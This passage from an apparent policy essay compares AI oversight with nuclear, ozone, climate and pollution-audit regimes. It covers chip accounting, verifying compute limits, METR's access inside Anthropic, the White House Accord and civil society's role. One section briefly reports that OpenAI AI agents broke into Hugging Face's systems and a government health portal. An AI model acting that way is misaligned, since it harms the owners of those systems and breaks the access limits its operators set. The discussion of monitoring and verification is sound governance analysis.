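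The company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the real emissions were higher.

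For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show how much each change contributed.

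AI audits differ greatly from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, but an auditor in either field has an incentive to please a company that can choose its own auditor. Six technology companies will create this incentive when they hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, if they can choose the auditors freely. Governments could copy the Gujarat design cheaply by collecting a fee from all developers and assigning the auditors themselves.

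Even an honest audit checks only what the standard covers. In January 2025, Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which means an auditor found that its way of managing AI risks met the standard. The certification does not show whether a particular model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### What could inspectors count?

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material. A developer needs many thousands of them to train a frontier model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. It found that proposals for controlling AI's physical inputs concentrate on the supply of chips, as nuclear controls concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium.

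Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium at a reprocessing plant, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000. Inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 114,200, the owner has to explain 800 missing chips and cannot blame measurement error.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips and their buyers, and a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run, and 10²⁰ operations per second as a capacity at which a computing cluster would attract scrutiny. One of the eight authors works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

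On these two figures, inspectors would have little time. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Chips usually run well below full speed during training, so three days may be more realistic. By comparison, the IAEA assumes a state would need weeks or months to convert most nuclear materials. An annual or even monthly visit would come too late to stop a forbidden training run, though it could still detect one afterwards.

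Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want some limits built into the hardware. For example, a chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed its licence, or a cluster might shut down when it reached its computation limit. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use, especially those that need changes to the chips.

Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. Eight kilograms of undeclared plutonium is alarming wherever it is found, but the same cluster of chips might train a dangerous model one week and forecast the weather the next. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to verify how chips are used. Chips would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model in training, and the developer would keep a record of the training data and methods. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen parts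 of the training from that record and check whether the results matched the fingerprints.

### Baker's case that checking can be manageable

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker studied how verification performed under three types of nuclear agreement to assess how hard it would be to verify an AI treaty. For AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, he concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no greater than those that nuclear arms control had managed.

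Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing a company's or a state's secrets. It also depends on governments setting up a first, incomplete system of checks early, with the legal authority to extend it quickly once they have the political will. The nuclear regime also developed gradually, with 40 years between the IAEA's founding and the Additional Protocol. An AI treaty might not have that long, which is a reason to start before governments agree on the final rules.

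*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches that a fuller system might include. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. If several are used together, one can fail without ruining the whole system, just as the IAEA does not depend on nuclear material accounts alone. Much of the equipment still needs research and testing.

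A common objection, which Hatz lists among the main criticisms of the nuclear comparison, is that AI is digital and therefore hard to detect. A material balance works for plutonium because removing some leaves less in the store. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the same method can account for chips but not for finished models. Inspectors would have to focus on the training of a model and on the large clusters that run it.

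Algorithms also keep improving, so a fixed limit on computation becomes weaker each year. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a sixth every year. After two years, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take a thirty-sixth of that, about 2.8 × 10²³. A ceiling of 10²⁵ would then allow models far more capable than intended. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium does not weaken in this way, because research does not change plutonium's explosive properties.

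Al Ramiah and colleagues concede this point and propose that experts revise the ceiling regularly, lowering it whenever tests show that a model has reached a given level of performance with less computation than before. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission change the Act's computing threshold without a new law. But as the ceiling falls, it applies to more companies and universities, and inspectors have to watch more clusters, including smaller ones.

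These objections limit Baker's argument without defeating it. The argument is convincing for an agreement about very large training runs, which need a lot of equipment in known places. It is much weaker for an agreement about what models can do, because inspectors cannot learn this by watching only the chips. They would also need to test the models and understand how the developer makes them, which requires access to the company.

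### METR inside Anthropic

The METR report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is a rare example of such access. Anthropic invited METR to examine how fast its models were improving and how much its use of AI in research had contributed. METR worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It received test scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews with staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, as METR acknowledges in a passage quoted in the thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

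METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Its best guess was that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, though it was very unsure of that number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

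This last finding supports the objection about algorithms. An inspector who had only counted Anthropic's chips and measured its training runs would have seen no sign that progress had doubled. Public tests would also have shown a smaller increase. The estimate Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7 times, while METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

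Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. An earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had been more open. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it.

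Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but it doesn't rule out showing it to a public authority that can keep it confidential.

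Under the IAEA's rules, inspectors withhold most of their findings from the public, but they can pass the relevant facts to a Board with the power to act. METR had no such body to report to. Anthropic could see the full report of about 100 pages and decided how much of it others could read.

METR has some independence from the companies. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. It has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. After comparing the public and private versions of the company's August risk report with other internal data, METR said that the public version understated the acceleration, which readers of that version could not have discovered for themselves.

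But METR was there by invitation. A company that dislikes a finding can decline to invite the evaluator back, while a state with a safeguards agreement is legally required to let inspectors in, though it may still refuse, as Iran has. Some governments could create a similar duty for AI companies. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. The Act applies to models that developers put on the EU market, so it is less clear how far it covers models that a company uses only internally, such as those METR's assessment depended on.

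Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators work permanently inside the leading developers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving them the same kind of access as employees. Permanent access would help evaluators notice changes that an 11-week visit might miss. But the company would still control what they could tell anyone else, unless a law or contract limited that control. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the full report once, but a legal duty to give a regulator every such report would also cover the next assessment and the other developers.

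## What power do companies have?

Companies gain power from ownership, from expertise that governments need when they write rules, from lobbying, and from self-regulation, in which they set and check their own rules. Anthropic, for example, could decide who read METR's full report because it owned the evidence in it. The mix of these sources differs between industries. American nuclear operators police one another strictly, but they need a government licence to run a plant. The chemical company DuPont was the largest producer of ozone-destroying substances and knew a great deal about replacing them. Oil companies lobby at the climate talks, and some of the largest belong to governments that negotiate there. AI developers have all four sources. They own the frontier models, employ many of the people who understand them best, lobby governments and largely check themselves.

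### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch crews at work, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's standards. Utilities help develop those standards, but INPO has the final say, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The team reports its criticisms to the utility's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private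 meeting each year, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It can also raise the utility's insurance premiums, because the insurer that the utilities jointly own considers the grades when setting them.

INPO keeps its reviews confidential to encourage staff to be frank about mistakes. The public cannot check them, but inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US government's regulator, can read them. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

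Joseph Rees explained why utilities accepted this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could close the whole industry. The law also makes them share the cost of an accident. Each American plant has $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public, and if the damage exceeds that, all operators must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, an accident that did $2 billion of damage would cost operators about $16 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that this arrangement made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

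Shared losses give companies a reason to want strict rules for everyone. Suppose an accident at any of 50 companies would cost each of them $1 billion, and a $5 million safety measure would cut one company's chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000. The measure saves that company an expected $1 million, so it has no financial reason to act alone. But if all 50 adopt it, each pays $5 million and avoids an expected $50 million of losses. The companies therefore benefit from an institute that can put pressure on reluctant members.

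Rees found that peer pressure still needed the regulator's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a harsh assessment of its recovery plan, and the company's chairman and president left early in 1988.

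The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended peer review to other countries in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its reviews are confidential too. Nearly all commercial reactor operators belong, but they answer to different national regulators and have no common insurer, so WANO has less to threaten them with. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when the plant melted down in 2011. Afterwards, WANO agreed to review every station at least once every four years instead of every six.

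INPO's record is good but hard to separate from the effect of government regulation, which also tightened after 1979. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it in time.

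Only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Some said it was too early to commit, and many still have only designs on paper. The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. If Rees was right that utilities took INPO's criticism more seriously when the regulator might act, fewer inspections could weaken INPO as well.

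### Why DuPont changed sides on ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, opposed regulation, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It looked for substitutes but cut back that research around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

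In September 1986, an American industry group that included DuPont accepted for the first time the need for some international limit on CFCs. DuPont said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. Yet on 4 March 1988, DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three senators that the company stop making CFCs, arguing that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

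In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasised profit as the reason DuPont supported a treaty restricting CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many companies could make. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell for more, but customers had no reason to switch unless governments restricted the old chemicals. A second explanation is that DuPont expected regulation anyway. An environmental group had sued the US government to force a decision on CFCs, and a treaty would at least restrict DuPont's European competitors too. DuPont said it was following the science.

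The timing suggests that all three mattered, at different moments. The NASA panel had not yet reported in 1986, so the threat of an American law better explains that year's change. Profit alone cannot explain why Heckert refused on 4 March to stop production and then reversed his position within three weeks, since the prospects for substitutes had hardly changed. New scientific evidence had appeared, but it also made stricter rules more likely, so DuPont may have been anticipating those rules as much as accepting the science.

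According to Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the industry had no commercial substitute for most uses of CFCs in 1987, and companies developed substitutes quickly once they knew that limits were coming. Governments therefore didn't have to wait for the industry to solve the problem before regulating. The book disputes the popular account that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had substitutes ready to sell.

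DuPont could also afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell their replacements to the same customers. An oil company that stopped selling oil would lose most of its business. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the oil company, because they sell little except access to their models. However, a rule that favoured safer models might still benefit whichever developer was better at making them.

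### Counting lobbyists at the climate talks

Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 1,602 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30 in Brazil in November 2025. AFP's *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* (2025) reports that they made up 3.8% of attendees, the largest share since the coalition began counting in 2021. The coalition's highest count was 2,456, at COP28 in Dubai, but that was only 3% of attendees because the conference was much larger.

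Kick Big Polluters Out's *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) describes how the group counts fossil fuel lobbyists. Researchers go through the UN's provisional list of participants line by line, using only the affiliations that people have disclosed. They count anyone whose organisation or delegation "can be reasonably assumed" to want to influence policy in favour of fossil fuels. This includes everyone who attends with a trade association that has oil companies on its board, whatever their own job is. They leave out banks and consultancies that have clients in many industries.

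The count may be too high because it included staff of the Danish wind company Ørsted, which still trades gas, and of Masdar, a renewable energy company owned by the United Arab Emirates. Patrick Pouyanné, the head of the French oil company TotalEnergies, objected that he was "not a lobbyist at all" and had come because he was invited. But the count may also be too low, because it could not include people who hid their links to the industry. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found that 54% of people in national delegations at COP30 withheld their affiliation or chose a vague category such as "guest".

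Counts of fossil fuel representatives at climate talks depend heavily on the definition used. The news agency AP found nearly 400 people with links to fossil fuels at COP27 in 2022, whereas Kick Big Polluters Out had counted 636. AP checked attendees' badges against lists of companies that own or operate mines, oil fields and gas plants (*Fossil fuel interests have large yet often murky presence at climate talks*).

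Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 companies and associations with poor records on climate policy, including banks, food producers and technology companies as well as fossil fuel groups. Their delegates in Antalya held 222 spare badges from national delegations, 203 badges from non-governmental organisations, 45 as guests of Türkiye and 31 as official members of national delegations. The total is about 500 people if the categories do not overlap. This does not mean that fewer fossil fuel lobbyists came than in Brazil, because the coalition selected the groups differently for the two summits.

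The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, found some 700 lobbyists for carbon capture at COP31, up from 531 a year earlier. Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide and burying it, which could let companies go on selling fossil fuels. ProPublica's *At a Doomed U.N. Conference, Saudi Arabia and Other Oil States Pushed Hard for an Unproven Climate Fix* reports that 45 of the lobbyists could enter closed negotiating sessions.

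The kind of badge a lobbyist holds probably matters more than the number of lobbyists, since some badges admit them to closed sessions, where they can advise a delegation while it negotiates. But a badge does not prove influence. ProPublica describes how drafts of the Antalya agreement lost their reference to a transition away from fossil fuels but kept a goal for carbon capture. Lobbyists would have wanted this, but Saudi Arabia and other oil-producing countries wanted it too, and they could block a text without any company's help. Showing that lobbyists changed the outcome would require tracing a particular request into a government's position. Depledge's account of lobbyists passing notes to oil exporters' delegations in the 1990s is closer to such evidence than any count of lobbyists.

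### AI executives at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, three AI executives had more public access when they briefed the UN Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download.

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common standards for testing models. Delangue said that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, with a handful of companies and countries far ahead of the rest. He recommended open models as one remedy and warned against decisions based on fear, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

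Each of them recommended something that suits his own company. Hugging Face depends on open models, and Anthropic already spends heavily on testing. Their proposals may still be right, but this is a reason for governments to hear from people without a product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, who also spoke, told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He said the race results from the companies' own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

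The executives did not persuade the US government, whose support mattered most to their proposals. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. The meeting ended without an agreement.

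Companies control what they own whether or not their lobbying succeeds. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new model safe, but without a regulator or a common standard, Anthropic also decides how much is necessary.

### The White House Accord and INPO's conditions

Six days after the briefing, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

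- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the results.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. The companies then agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

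Like INPO, this is self-regulation after a series of alarming incidents. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics portal in June (RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports both incidents). But the conditions that made INPO work are only partly met here.

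An accident at one AI company does not yet threaten the others in the way that Three Mile Island threatened every nuclear utility. Other developers went on releasing models after the OpenAI incidents, and a customer who loses trust in OpenAI can buy from Google. In the earlier example, each of the 50 companies lost $1 billion whenever any of them had an accident. If OpenAI's competitors instead gained customers from its accidents, they would have no financial reason to pay for an institute that made OpenAI safer. A disaster that killed many people would probably be different, because governments might then restrict every frontier model. But AI companies would have to act out of fear of such a disaster, whereas the utilities acted after an accident had already happened.

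Competition also makes peer review harder. In 1979, most American utilities had local monopolies, so their engineers could inspect each other's plants without competing for customers. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods, which is why Anthropic cut so much from METR's report. An institute with its own permanent staff could reduce this problem, though developers would still have to trust it with secrets worth billions of dollars.

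The larger gap is that no American agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors, with the power to close them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties and that Trump has said companies should police themselves. The accord does say it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. The European Commission can fine developers, so it has some of the NRC's role for models on the EU market.

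INPO applies one set of standards to every plant and gives grades that chief executives can compare. The American AI companies have promised to meet and develop shared standards, but the January deadline covers only each company's internal ones. An auditor could therefore confirm that two companies both follow their own rules, even if one company's rules are much weaker.

The oil industry's experience shows that a copy of INPO can easily lose its independence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would add to strong federal regulation. The commission wanted it to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry,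 but in 2011 the institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization.

An AI version of INPO would be stronger if a public authority could read its audits, as the NRC can read INPO's reviews. Governments could also require all frontier developers to help pay compensation for a major accident at any one of them. That would give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety before a disaster happens.

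### Do the largest companies want rules that protect them?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation they want and use it to keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Compliance costs can also keep competitors out, even if nobody intends it. A safety test that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but half if it is $20 million.

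In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of giving warnings about AI that would lead to rules against open models and leave a few companies in control. Two years later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Both critics had a stake in the debate, since Meta was releasing open models and the Trump administration wanted fewer rules.

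Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law whose main requirements exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A threshold like this answers much of the objection about small competitors, because anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it. The companies have also sometimes lobbied for weaker regulation. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had pressed the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for global rules.

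A rule can benefit both a large company and the public. Limits on CFCs gave DuPont a market for its substitutes and also protected the ozone layer. Governments can ask whether a proposed rule would still make sense if someone else had suggested it, rather than trying to establish a company's motives. A duty to report serious incidents passes that test easily, since it costs little and falls hardest on the companies with the most incidents. Governments would need much stronger evidence to justify a licence that only existing developers could obtain.

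The White House Accord is voluntary, so it puts no legal obstacle in front of new competitors. The danger is that it could persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary. The utilities that created INPO could not avoid regulation this way, because the NRC already existed and stayed in place.

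## What influence does civil society have?

Campaign groups, unions and consumer bodies own no reactors or AI models and have no vote in the treaty bodies described so far. Any influence they have comes mostly from access to meetings, knowledge that officials need, and public pressure.

### What outsiders may do in each regime

The UN climate convention is unusually open to observers. A qualified organisation that asks to observe a session may do so unless at least a third of the parties present object. The secretariat recognises nine groups of observers: environmental organisations, business and industry, local governments, Indigenous peoples, researchers, trade unions, women and gender groups, young people, and farmers. Observers can therefore include industry lobbyists as well as campaigners.

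Observers can attend plenary meetings, submit papers and speak when the chair invites them, usually after governments have finished. They cannot vote, and their objections do not block consensus. They can normally sit in on the larger negotiating groups, although the chair may close a group at any time. Much of the hard bargaining happens in smaller consultations that observers often cannot enter.

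Some civil society groups get into negotiations by joining a government's delegation. In the 1990s, lawyers from the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a London non-profit, advised small island states and sat on their delegations. The islands gained legal expertise they could not otherwise afford, and the lawyers could help write proposals instead of just commenting on them.

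NGOs can observe the IAEA's yearly General Conference, but not the largely closed Board meetings where governors decide whether a state has broken its obligations. Outsiders have still supplied important evidence. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and that December a Washington research institute published satellite images of it. Inspectors first visited the site in February 2003. It is disputed whether the exiles discovered the site themselves or learned of it from a government.

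A 2012 EU regulation requires European standards bodies to encourage and facilitate participation by consumer, environmental and social organisations, and the EU helps fund a few umbrella groups for this purpose. These groups can send experts to committees, propose wording and give opinions on drafts, but only national standards bodies vote. Not having a vote matters less during drafting, when experts look for wording that everyone can accept. Having too few people is a bigger problem, because an organisation with two specialists cannot follow every working group.

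### When access leads to influence

International organisations became much more open to NGOs, companies and foundations between 1950 and 2010. In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014) examined how much access the formal rules of 298 bodies within 50 organisations gave these groups over that period. They found that access had grown in every issue area and world region.

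Research into why some bodies are more open than others found that organisations opened up more when they needed outsiders' expertise or other resources, and when more of their member states were democracies. Governments' concern for national sovereignty made organisations less open. Access remained most limited in security and finance, and in bodies that take final decisions. The IAEA Board, which takes decisions about security, fits this pattern. Earlier researchers had exaggerated how far a general belief in participation explained why organisations opened up, because they paid too much attention to unusually open ones.

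Formal access does not show which outsiders take part, and *Non-State Participation in International Organizations 1998–2017* (2024) points out that researchers have had little systematic knowledge of this.

Attendance does not guarantee influence either. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2016) draws on a survey of more than 400 NGOs involved in five international organisations and on interviews with officials. It argues that NGOs gain influence through exchange, giving officials information they lack and getting access in return. It compares this explanation with three others, based on money, networks of allied groups and the ability to mobilise public opinion.

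The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016) applies survey results to a group that wants the UN Environment Programme to protect mangroves in Madagascar. It advises the group to share its knowledge of local practices, connect with groups elsewhere, and get involved early in decisions, when NGOs have most influence. But NGOs may overestimate their own influence. Officials may also give more access to groups they already agree with, so a survey cannot easily show whether the access or the agreement came first.

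If the exchange argument is right, civil society is at a disadvantage on frontier AI, because most groups that campaign on AI know less about the newest models than the developers do. A mangrove group, by contrast, knows things about its coast that UN officials don't. METR is an exception among AI non-profits because it can test models itself, but it depends on developers for access. Groups that document how AI affects workers, patients or welfare claimants can also offer information that developers may not have collected.

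### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

Campaigners' greatest success in the nuclear field is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, though every nuclear-armed state rejects it. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of NGOs, won the Nobel Peace Prize that year for its part in achieving the treaty.

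ICAN and the Red Cross shifted the debate about nuclear weapons from military strategy to what a nuclear explosion does to people. Governments held three conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014, where relief organisations explained that they could not cope with the casualties. Disarmament talks usually take place at a conference in Geneva that works by consensus. All nine nuclear-armed states are members, so any of them could have blocked a ban there. Sympathetic governments went to the UN General Assembly instead, where a majority could start negotiations. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained.

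The nuclear weapons ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. Nearly all the parties had already given up the right to nuclear weapons under the NPT. The president of the General Assembly told the conference that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total is likely to grow (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)).

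Supporters argue that the treaty has had effects anyway. Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had expanded its compensation law for test victims. The timing suggests a link, but British veterans had been campaigning since the 1980s, so the treaty was at most one influence among several. A clearer result is the UN-managed programme agreed at the conference, which will match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. The parties put off a trust fund to pay for assistance.

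Supporters also expect the ban to make nuclear weapons less respectable, even in countries that reject it. Some investors have responded, including the large Dutch pension fund ABP, which announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies involved in making nuclear weapons. Campaigners often cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined that treaty but used almost none of these mines in the following decades. The precedent is weaker for nuclear weapons, because an army can replace landmines with other weapons, while nuclear-armed governments regard their arsenals as the basis of their security.

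A majority of states could ban a dangerous kind of AI in the same way, without American or Chinese consent. The ban might influence investors and public opinion, but it would not bind either country. Its effect would depend largely on whether American and Chinese developers could do without the banned system as easily as armies can do without landmines.

### Who elected the campaigners?

Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, set out the democratic objection to multi-stakeholder bodies in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018). Nobody elects the participants. The convener decides which groups count as stakeholders and often who speaks for them, and the people supposedly represented cannot remove their representatives. Large companies and well-funded NGOs can afford to attend everything. Governments, which at least have legal duties to their citizens, become one participant among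 many, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad decision.

Defenders reply that purely intergovernmental talks exclude affected people too. Many governments are not freely elected, and even an elected one may ignore a minority, as when it wants to mine land where an Indigenous people lives. The observer group for Indigenous peoples at the climate talks gives such communities a way to speak without relying on their own government. Similarly, a government that hopes to attract data centres for AI may not want to raise the complaints of people who live beside them.

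Gleckman's objection is strong against giving unelected groups a vote or a veto. It is weaker against letting them read drafts, present evidence and demand a published answer, because governments still make the decision and can be blamed for it. His point about money applies in both cases, since a group must pay for staff and travel to use any right to speak. The EU partly addresses this by funding consumer and environmental groups' work on standards, although groups that rely on public money may hesitate to criticise their funders.

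Choosing ordinary people by lottery avoids relying on self-appointed representatives or favouring the wealthy. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change selected 100 people from around the world this way and presented the group's conclusions at the COP26 climate conference, but governments had no duty to respond.

### Who got into the UN Dialogue in Geneva?

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN AI Panel. The resolution opens the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" but excludes military uses of AI. The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026.

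Governments chose their own delegations. Representatives of companies, universities and NGOs needed a signed letter of nomination from their organisation, and the organisers reviewed every registration. The United Nations did not admit individuals without an affiliation, so an independent researcher, or someone harmed by an AI system, needed an organisation to nominate them.

Over 3,000 people attended the Dialogue in Geneva, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of more than 1,000 other organisations, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the figures higher, at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. A government and an outside organisation jointly chaired each of the four thematic discussions. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies,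 co-chaired the safety discussion. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future* (Finlay, 2026), published a few days before the meeting, she recalled the G7 summit in June, where the leaders of rich democracies met technology executives while the rest of the world looked on. She contrasted the summit with the UN AI Panel's first report, and saw the Geneva meeting as another chance to build a shared foundation.

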